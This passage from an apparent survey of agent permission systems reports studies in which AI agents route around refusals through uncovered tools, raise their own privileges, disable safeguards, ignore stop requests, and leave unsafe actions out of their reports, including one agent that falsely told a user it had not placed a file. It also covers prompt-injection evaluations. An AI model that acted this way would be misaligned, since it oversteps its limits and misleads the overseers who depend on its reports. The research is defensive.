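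A host's rules can also have gaps, even if its agents obey every refusal. GPT-5.4-nano started with a tool that the rule didn't cover in 15 of its 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 6 of its 20. In those runs, the file reached the folder without any refusal. In the nine runs where these models were refused, they didn't place the file.

Under the effect-scoped rule, no file reached the folder in 60 runs, and agents still recovered from at least seven out of ten simulated faults. But the agents kept trying, and GPT-4o-mini attempted another tool in all ten runs after a refusal with a hint. The rule held because its list of tools was complete. A developer who later added another file tool would have to remember to add it to the list.

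Lian and colleagues therefore propose that a refusal should apply to the effect for the rest of the session, which they call effect-level denial. Let Dₜ be the set of effects that the host has refused up to step t. The requirement is

no call that runs after step t produces an effect in Dₜ

This rule is stateful and is a safety property in Schneider's sense. A monitor can enforce it as long as the monitor can determine which effects a call would have.

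### Removing hints and remembering refusals

The host can distinguish a refusal from a fault, so it can remove hints from its refusals and leave them in error messages. It can also record refused effects and check each later call against that record. Lian and colleagues compared these measures with several alternatives on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek Flash. The table gives the average results when the failure message originally contained a hint.

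| Measure | High-risk refused effects reached (%) | Recovery from faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 83 |
| Remove all hints | 18 | 34 |
| Remove hints from refusals only | 18 | 82 |
| Prompt rule: don't reach a refused result another way | 39 | 71 |
| The same rule, plus permission to recover from faults | 46 | 80 |
| Structured refusal that states its scope and labels the hint as advice | 44 | 77 |
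| Second model that reviews each call | 7 | 9 |
| Memory of refused effects | 0 | 81 |
| Memory, with hints removed from refusals | 0 | 82 |

Removing hints from refusals cut the high-risk rate from 63 to 18 percent and barely affected recovery. The remaining 18 percent came from agents that found the second tool by themselves, and the memory stopped those cases too.

The zero follows from the memory's design, because the host recognized each effect with the same test that the researchers used to score the run. It is more informative to look at how often the memory refused a later call. With the hints still there, it did so in 61 percent of the runs that began with a refusal. After the host removed them, this fell to 15 percent. Removing hints therefore prevents many useless attempts, even if the memory would have stopped them anyway.

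The prompt rules did worse because they only added text for the model to weigh against the hint. GPT-6 Luna mostly followed the first rule, and the share of high-risk runs in which it reached the refused effect fell from 72 to 17 percent. GPT-4o-mini still reached it in 85 percent of those runs. When the rule also allowed recovery from faults, the agents recovered more often but also got around more refusals.

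The reviewing model, GPT-4o-mini, had the opposite problem and blocked too many calls. It blocked 90 percent of the calls it reviewed after a refusal, but also 88 percent of those after a fault, although its instructions allowed agents to switch tools after a fault. It had to infer why a call had failed from the same text the agent saw. A stronger model might infer this more accurately, but the host can identify its own refusals without inference.

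A refusal can still include a reason, as Conseca's do, and the refusals without hints in this study stated the policy. It can also be safe for a refusal to suggest a step that could get the original call allowed, such as SecureGARD's lookup of an unverified recipient. A recovery hint, by contrast, suggests another way to do what the rule forbids.

A real host also has to decide how broadly to record a refused effect. Suppose the monitor refuses a payment of 1,000 euros to a stranger's account. If the memory records "paying anyone", the monitor will also block Maria's refund. If it records "paying 1,000 euros to this account", the agent can still send 999 euros. Recording "paying this account" would avoid both problems.

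Some refusals are only temporary. The Sapien rule for the refund blocks `send_money` until the agent has listed the transactions, and if the memory made this refusal permanent, Maria would never get her money. The host should remember a refusal only if the effect itself is forbidden, and delete the record if the user later approves the payment. Lian and colleagues' scenarios don't test when to remember a refusal or when to delete it, because each refusal forbade the whole effect and nothing later changed that. The memory blocked nothing in 516 runs with faults, but those runs contained no refusal for it to remember, so it is still unknown how often it would block legitimate work later in a session.

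### Larger and newer models

The nine models were all low-cost, and the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash. A larger model that reasons before acting might detect that a hint conflicts with a refusal, but it might also find more routes around the refusal on its own. Tests by the developers of larger models offer some evidence on this, though they don't vary the hint.

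OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after Codex's automatic reviewer has refused a command. The refusal includes an instruction to avoid similar actions. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's attempts nearly always consisted of retrying something similar.

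In a second test, the barrier came from the environment, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations had low stakes. The higher rates are consistent with Lian and colleagues' finding that agents treat unexplained failures as faults, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks.

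Explicit limits also helped in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the same system card. GPT-6 Astra worked on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these results may not apply to real systems.

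OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools to estimate how its models behave in ordinary work. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra's flagged behavior included changing a safeguard and bypassing access controls without asking the user. Its rate was only 0.063 percent, but most tasks probably never led to a refusal, so the rate doesn't measure how the model behaves after one.

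The same problem affects a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. It also caught the model starting other agents with permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

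### How agents respond to ordinary errors

Agents also overstep when they meet ordinary errors, including ones unrelated to permissions. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated harmless problems, such as a missing file, a web page that didn't exist or a file the agent wasn't allowed to read. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65 percent), the agent behaved in a way the researchers classed as unsafe, with medium or high severity. This included searching far beyond the task, contacting strangers, weakening security settings, disclosing private data and making false reports. In 406 successful runs without errors, they found only one such case.

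In two of the seven kinds of error, the agent lacked permission to read a local file. In 144 GPT-5 runs with one of these errors, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases where the agent raised its own privileges. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort didn't make unsafe behavior less common. Across all models, the agents' final reports left out 41 percent of the unsafe actions they had completed.

The overall rate of 65 percent depends on the choice of errors, since more than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved a missing web page. It also depends on a language model's judgments of what counts as unsafe. Human experts agreed with the model's labels for the type of behavior 96.5 percent of the time, but when a second model checked 150 of the unsafe runs, the two models agreed on whether anything unsafe had happened in only 82 percent of them.

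Errors made runs two to three times as long, and the runs with unsafe behavior were the longest. A host could therefore stop an agent after a certain number of steps, but Jha and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that this kept agents from completing many tasks. Codex and Claude Code limit the number of refusals instead. That catches an agent whose actions the monitor keeps refusing, but not one that switches to a tool no rule covers, because it receives no further refusals.

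Persistence can also be harmless. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without restrictions enforced by the operating system. The strictest setting limited which internet addresses the agents could reach, where they could write files and what privileges they had. The agents learned of each limit only through an ordinary error.

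On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. The agents rarely gave up, and early stops rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent of runs. Timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. The agents were especially persistent in trying to reach the network. Runs with any network blocks averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 for privilege blocks.

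Davidovich and colleagues studied two of the tasks more closely, with 100 restricted runs of each. The median cost of a run roughly tripled, and they attributed 97 percent of the increase to building workarounds, such as compiling software that the agent could no longer download. These workarounds took extra time and money, but they broke no rule because they stayed within the enforced limits. Working around a block leads to a violation only when someone wants to forbid an outcome but has blocked just one route to it.

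A developer can predict which tasks such restrictions will make harder by running known solutions under them before any agent tries the tasks. For 32 of the solvable tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the restrictions, and the agents' success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent.

### Asking an agent to stop

A system can also ask an agent to stop without forcing it to. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this with a notice on a server telling AI agents to disconnect. The agents' only task was to check how much disk space was free. They had valid credentials, so they could have ignored the notice.

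GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the notice in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, usually failed to engage with it. In a smaller test, where the agent's instructions stated that the server's owner had authorized the check, GPT-4o continued in four of five trials. An owner may want that, but it shows that the notice's effect depends entirely on how the model responds to it.

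Agents were less likely to stop once they had started working. Munirathinam gave them a longer server check and sent a request to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished the task in all 40 trials. They always acknowledged the request when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in a tool's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the request appeared in a tool's output.

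Developers can't simply train models to obey every request to stop, because an attacker could plant a fake one in a tool's output to interrupt legitimate work. But training a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs may also make it ignore genuine requests to stop.

The host can avoid this dependence on the model by ending the run when it detects the signal. In another experiment with six models, Munirathinam found that agents stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120 trials (23 percent), while the host stopped them in all 120 and interrupted none of 60 runs without a signal. As with the memory of refused effects, the perfect score follows from the design, and it holds only for agents whose tool calls all pass through the host.

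### Testing whether a refusal holds

A developer can adapt Lian and colleagues' method to test a particular host. For the banking assistant, the test could go as follows, with a test account and invented data:

1. List the effects that the rule should prevent, such as money leaving the account for a stranger.
2. For each effect, list every tool that can produce it. For a payment, this might include `send_money`, `schedule_payment`, and a web browser or shell with access to the bank.
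3. Give the agent a task that calls for the effect, refuse the first relevant call, and leave the other tools available. Use the host's real refusal message, and repeat the test with a recovery hint added.
4. Check the account to see whether the money has left. For other effects, check the mailbox, the files or the access settings.
5. Run the same task with the effect permitted and a simulated fault in place of the refusal, to see whether the agent can still recover.

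The fourth step should not rely on the agent's report. In one run with the real file server, GPT-6 Luna placed the file in the folder and then told the user it couldn't do so. A user who read only that report would have believed the data was safe.

Each test needs many runs, because even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 percent. The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the wording of the refusals changes.

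The call log helps locate a failure. If the money left before the monitor refused anything, the rule doesn't cover one of the tools. If it left after a refusal, the monitor did not apply that refusal to the other tools that could make the same payment.

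## Measuring what the restrictions cost

To judge a permission rule, a developer has to count both the attacks it excludes and the useful work it prevents. Tiffany and colleagues did this for Sapien, whose rules describe permitted sequences of calls. With a few additions, their procedure looks like this:

1. Choose tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether Maria has received her 50 euros. Include some tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent reads.
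2. Run each task several times without an attacker, first with no rule, then with an allowlist for the task, and then with the stateful rule. Keep the model and the tools the same.
3. Record whether the agent completes the task, which calls the monitor refuses, how often the agent retries, how long the run takes, how much it costs and how often the host asks the user.
4. Read the refused calls and mark the refusals that were wrong.
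5. Pair each task with goals that an attacker might have, and count how many of them each rule excludes.

A person has to read the refused calls because a refusal can be right even when nobody is attacking, such as when the agent tries to send the same refund twice. Some runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, has a separate category for runs that end without a clear outcome because a tool or the environment failed. Without such a category, a developer might blame the rule for a server failure.

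A task that only the unrestricted agent completes is not always a loss either, because the agent may have broken a rule to complete it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In one run, a customer didn't want to give any identifying details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe", got into an account that way and completed the task. When the unrestricted agent used the model GPT-OSS-20B, it broke at least one company rule in every task it completed. A monitor that prevented those violations would have lowered the completion rate without blocking any legitimate work.

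### Tasks lost on AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Tiffany and colleagues used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). In each run, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the rule. AgentDojo supplied 97 short tasks, most of which take five turns or fewer.

For longer tasks they used Toolathlon, a benchmark from *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) that covers 32 real applications with 604 tools. Its 108 tasks take about 20 turns on average. In one, the agent has to find homework submissions in a mailbox, run each student's latest program and enter a grade in the course software. The requests are short and leave details for the agent to work out. Two thirds of the tasks start with realistic data, such as a course with dozens of students. A script checks the final state of each task.

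Toolathlon also has a tool that runs any Python code, which would let an agent do almost anything in a single permitted call, so Tiffany and colleagues removed it for all agents. Because of the cost, they ran all 108 tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash only and compared all four models on a random subset of 20 tasks.

| Measure | No rule | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks lost, out of 97 | (baseline) | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
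| Toolathlon subset: runs completed, out of 80 | 45 | fewer than 43 | 43 |
| Toolathlon: refused calls per task | 0 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
| Toolathlon: seconds per task | 548 | 577 | 679 |
| AgentDojo: seconds per task | 12 to 62 | 30 to 62 | 66 to 144 |
| AgentDojo: attacks excluded (%) | 0 | 82.7 to 86.8 | 93.2 to 95.2 |
| Toolathlon: attacks excluded (%) | 0 | 32.4 | 64.6 |

The ranges cover the four models. The last Toolathlon figures for refusals, time and attacks are for the full set with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

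The difference between 43 and 45 completed runs is too small to prove much. If a share p of n independent runs succeeds, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Sapien, this is

√(0.5375 × 0.4625 / 80) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points, and the value for the unrestricted agent is almost the same. The two rates differ by only 2.5 points, and the standard error of their difference is about 7.9 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 13.

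This calculation is rough because all the runs used the same 20 tasks, so comparing the outcomes task by task is better. With Sapien, the agent completed one more task with Claude Sonnet 5, the same number with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one fewer with Gemini 3.8 Flash and two fewer with Claude Opus 5. So at least three runs went worse and at least one went better. If coin flips decided four such cases, a split of at least three to one in either direction would occur 10 times out of 16.

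Agents' results also vary from run to run when no rule restricts them. When Li, Zhao and colleagues ran each Toolathlon task three times with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it completed 51.9 percent of them at least once but only 20.4 percent every time. The outcome of nearly a third of the tasks changed between runs. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer who runs each task only once can't tell whether the rule caused a particular failure. The AgentDojo result is somewhat more reliable because Sapien lost at least one task with each of the four models.

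### Why a finer rule can lose fewer tasks

On AgentDojo, the allowlist lost fewer tasks than the Sapien rules for two of the four models, but on Toolathlon it did worse than they did. One would expect it to lose fewer tasks on both benchmarks, because an allowlist permits more calls than a Sapien rule that uses the same tools.

A model writing an allowlist has to permit a tool completely or not at all. If a tool is risky and the request doesn't clearly call for it, the model tends to leave it out, and the agent gets stuck if it needs that tool later. A Sapien rule can permit the same tool for a narrow purpose, such as writing only to `/workspace/result.md`.

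The rule may also help the agent plan. Sapien shows the agent the whole rule, which lists the expected steps in order. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it made 19.9 percent fewer model calls with Sapien. On the one extra task that Claude Sonnet 5 completed with Sapien, the unrestricted agent had run out of turns.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to the allowlist, because Sapien's rule writer had a second model call to correct its draft and the allowlist's writer did not. A second call might have restored some of the missing tools.

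### Causes of lost tasks

A developer can often find out why a task failed by passing the recorded calls and results of a successful unrestricted run through the monitor, without running the tools again. If the monitor refuses a call that a person considers correct, the rule is too tight. Such a refusal usually has one of four causes.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess about the data's format | The monitor refuses the right value because it is written differently | Add an invented sample result to the tool's documentation, or compare the value with earlier results |
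| Missing read permission | The refused call only looks something up | Permit harmless read-only tools by default |
| Over-literal check | A language model rejects a call that serves the request | Ask a narrower question, or check the record's number in code |
| Unforeseen obstacle | A tool error comes just before the refusal | Permit a second route in advance, or ask the user |

In the refund example, the rule writer could guess the date format wrong. If `was_last_week` expects "2026-11-24" and the bank writes "24 Nov", the predicate finds no payment and the monitor blocks the refund. An invented sample in the documentation would prevent this without showing the rule writer any text that an attacker could have planted.

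Tiffany and colleagues found that the checking model applied the user's request too literally in a task about rent. The user asked the agent to update a "standing order", but the bank's data stored the rent as a one-time payment, so the model rejected the update.

Some remedies make the rule less secure. For example, an agent that may read any web page can open one that an attacker chose. In the AgentDojo tests, 16.1 percent of the attacks that remained possible under Sapien relied on such broad read access. Adding a second way to make payments is also risky, unless the rule limits the recipient and amount equally for both.

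Agents sometimes fail under restrictions because the test includes tasks that no agent could complete within them, such as a task that requires a forbidden action. Davidovich and colleagues ran coding agents under operating-system restrictions and found that seven of their 89 tasks had become impossible. The agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 89 tasks, but by 2.4 to 13.5 points without the seven impossible ones.

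Davidovich and colleagues also found five tasks whose checking scripts checked for something the task didn't require. In one, agents had built the right program but put it in a folder where the script didn't look. After the researchers corrected the script, the success rate on that task under the restrictions rose from 0 to 80.6 percent.

### Tasks that change along the way

Other measurements show much larger losses than Sapien's. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested existing defenses on 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. (Trident's developers counted 20 AgentDojo tasks as data-dependent, which is a broader category.)

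The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Tool Filter is an allowlist written at the start of the task. DRIFT also sets a plan and constraints at the start, but a language model can approve departures from them.

| Model | No defense (%) | Tool Filter (%) | Progent (%) | CaMeL (%) | DRIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
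| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

Tool Filter usually left out tools that seemed unnecessary at first but turned out to be essential. Progent updates its rules during the task, but its mistakes added up over many steps until it blocked almost every useful tool.

These results show that restrictions can make agents much less useful, but they don't show how Sapien would do on AgentDyn, because neither group tested it there. The models that wrote the rules were also much older than those in Sapien's tests. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so that runs would not stop halfway, but this removed one way to recover from a rule that is too strict.

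Task length alone can't explain the difference, since AgentDyn's tasks take about 7 steps and Toolathlon's about 20. It probably matters more whether the rule writer can foresee the steps from the user's request. In tests on ReplanInject, the benchmark for Trident, CaMeL also completed few tasks when it could not plan them in advance.

### Refusals and retries

On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84 percent of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare (54 in 388 runs), but an allowed call followed only 31 percent of them. The agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks that had a refusal.

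The difference depends on which call the monitor refuses. In a long task, the agent can often get the same information another way. In AgentDojo, the monitor mostly refused the action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment. If the rule for that action has the wrong condition, the agent has no permitted alternative and either repeats the call or gives up.

The number of refusals can be a misleading measure of how much restrictions hinder agents. Across all four models on AgentDojo, the allowlist refused only one call, because the agents could see the list and usually stopped when a tool was missing instead of trying to use it. On Toolathlon, however, some agents kept trying to use missing tools until they reached a limit of 200 retries.

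Sah and colleagues studied refusals by a language model that checked each proposed action in τ-bench. They concluded that agents recover poorly, because in most settings no more than about a quarter of the runs with a refusal or a tool error succeeded. However, their agents used small models that often failed even without them. Runs with neither refusals nor tool errors succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, and runs with refusals but no tool errors succeeded 18.7 percent. Most of the failures after a refusal therefore probably had other causes.

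More retries would hardly have helped the agents. After more than 95 percent of the refusals, the next attempt had a different outcome. In the 28 cases where the checker refused three times in a row, it gave the same reason each time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the study, and it rates the certainty of the study's main finding as very low.

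### Time and money

A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien, 24 percent longer than the 548 seconds it took without a rule. Writing the rule took 148 of the 679 seconds. The rest of the run took 531 seconds, slightly less than the whole unrestricted run, because the agent needed fewer model calls.

On short tasks, writing the rule takes most of the time. It took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, or 65 to 69 percent of the total. A user who asks for a simple refund might wait longer for the rule than for the payment. If Sapien has to fill a gap in the rule during the task, that adds another 74 to 196 seconds.

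Checking a call is fast by comparison. An ordinary check takes less than a millisecond, though some rules require querying a language model, which adds 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task. A refusal adds more time, because the agent has to propose another call, which takes 4 to 11 seconds. To reduce the wait, Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing rules for similar tasks or letting the agent start once the first part of its rule is ready.

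They report times but not prices. Other groups' figures show how much the price depends on how often a system calls a language model:

- *ClawGuard* (2026), which derives rules and checks calls against them, used 4.98 percent more tokens on average in web, operating-system and programming tasks.
- *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model review calls that would change something. On airline tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, this raised the total cost by 7 to 21 percent, depending on the model. It also added 13 to 45 seconds per task.
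- Sah and colleagues' system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as a plain agent. But it called a model three times for each step, to plan, act and check, so the checks caused only part of the increase.

A restricted agent can also cost more to run because it looks for other ways to do the task. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest setting, the cost per task rose by between 16.0 and 167.3 percent. The agent based on Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks but had the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. A developer who measured only cost or only success rate could easily choose the wrong model.

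### Requests to the user

Sapien doesn't ask the user about refused calls. For systems that do, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the total number of approvals the agent needed in the tasks it completed, and the share of tasks it can complete with at most k approvals each.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much restrictions limit an agent, because it measures a restricted agent that may not ask for any approvals against an unrestricted agent that never has to ask. In practice, many products require the user to approve every consequential action. When the researchers applied that requirement to an ordinary agent based on o3-mini, it could complete only 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without an approval.

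FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and needs approval only for calls that break its rules. It completed 50.1 percent of the tasks without an approval. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so that the model can avoid calls that would need approval. Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of the tasks without an approval.

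The total number of approvals is hard to interpret alone because it leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that fails more often can appear to need less help. On a set of 97 tasks with the model o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7 percent with 36.8 approvals on average, and Prudentia completed 73.2 percent with 19.2. That is about one approval for every two completed tasks with FIDES and one for every four with Prudentia.

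Part of the saving comes from letting the user approve a text instead of each call that results from it, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But a user who overlooks a planted instruction in the email approves that too, and the monitor will not prompt for approval of the resulting call.

### Testing a rule against a hijacked agent

Most studies measure security by planting attacks and counting how many succeed, as Shi and colleagues did with Progent. The result combines two probabilities:

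attack success rate = P(agent is hijacked) × P(rule permits the attack, given that the agent is hijacked)

If the model rarely falls for the planted text, the test provides little information about the rule. Suppose planted text hijacked the agent in 1 percent of Toolathlon's 212 attack cases. The expected number of successful attacks would be 1.4 with an allowlist that permits 67.6 percent of them and 0.8 with a Sapien rule that permits 35.4 percent, a difference too small for a single test to detect.

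In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent models resisted all 20 planted attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks without any defense. The test could therefore show only how adding a defense affected legitimate tasks. With a strict allowlist of payees, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent, because the monitor blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Similarly, *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent under handwritten rules, and neither system let any planted attacks through.

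Tiffany and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is already hijacked and ask whether the rule permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They call this analytical security. They trust the model to write the initial rule and to fill gaps from text that no attacker could have influenced. Otherwise, they assume that the agent can propose any call, that every check by a language model passes, and that a gap filled from text an attacker could have influenced permits everything.

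For each combination of a task and an attacker's goal, they proceed as follows:

1. If the rule forbids a tool that the attack can't do without, they count the attack as excluded.
2. If AgentDojo supplies a sequence of calls for the attack and the rule permits it, they count the attack as possible.
3. Otherwise, a language model that knows the rule and the goal searches for a permitted sequence. If it finds one, the attack is possible.
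4. If the search finds nothing, a person decides.

Under the refund rule, an attacker who wants 1,000 euros needs `send_money`. The rule permits that tool, so the first step doesn't settle whether the attack is possible. AgentDojo-style calls that pay the attacker would fail the rule's conditions, so a search would have to find another way to meet them. If last week's only incoming payment was Maria's 50 euros, no other way exists, and the rule excludes the attack.

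This test also changes which cases count. *Bounded Agents* used only 609 combinations for its planted attacks, because the benchmark must define an injection for each case and the attack must involve a suitable tool call. Tiffany and colleagues used 949, including tasks in which the agent would never normally read the attacker's text.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) uses seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code works as specified, to limit which tools an agent can call in each AgentDojo task. The limits reduced the success rate of planted attacks from 48 percent to 7 percent. When Alhindi assumed that the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73 percent of attacks. The limits did not significantly reduce the number of tasks the agent completed.

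A misleading sentence and a stolen payment count equally in the share of attacks excluded. The share also doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to hijack the agent, so it is not the probability that the user is safe. The result depends on human judgment too, because a search that finds no attack doesn't prove that none exists.

### Attacks that remain possible

Sapien's rules excluded 93 to 95 percent of the attacks on AgentDojo, but only 64.6 percent on the full Toolathlon set. Much of this difference comes from the choice of attacks. Many of AgentDojo's attacks require a tool that the user's task doesn't need, so even an allowlist excludes more than 80 percent of them. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals that use the same tools and data as each task. One goal, for a task about compiling interview feedback, was to turn a rejected candidate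 into a "strong hire".

Tiffany and colleagues classify 82.1 percent of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 84 percent of those on Toolathlon as harmful content inside a permitted call. For example, the agent has to write the interview summary, and ordinary code can't judge whether the summary is faithful. This category also includes tasks where the user told the agent to follow instructions that an attacker could have written.

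A monitor that checks only tool calls can't prevent attacks that work entirely through the agent's answer. One AgentDojo goal is to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer, and it accounts for 36 percent of the attacks that remained possible there. A hijacked assistant summarizing an inbox could likewise tell the user to call a fraudulent phone number.

In other cases, Sapien could have expressed a tighter rule, but the model wrote a loose one. These cases made up 1.8 percent of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16 percent on Toolathlon. Often the rule named a folder instead of a file, so the agent could change other files in that folder. In one AgentDojo case, the model misspelled the name of an argument, so the rule put no condition on the real argument. A program could catch this kind of error by comparing the rule with the tool's documentation.

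The Toolathlon percentages mean that about 75 of the 212 attacks remained, about 12 of them because of loose rules. If the model had written those rules as tightly as Sapien's language allows, the share of attacks excluded would have risen from 64.6 to about 70 percent. Stopping the other 63 would require a reliable way to judge the content itself, such as having a person compare the interview summary with the original feedback.
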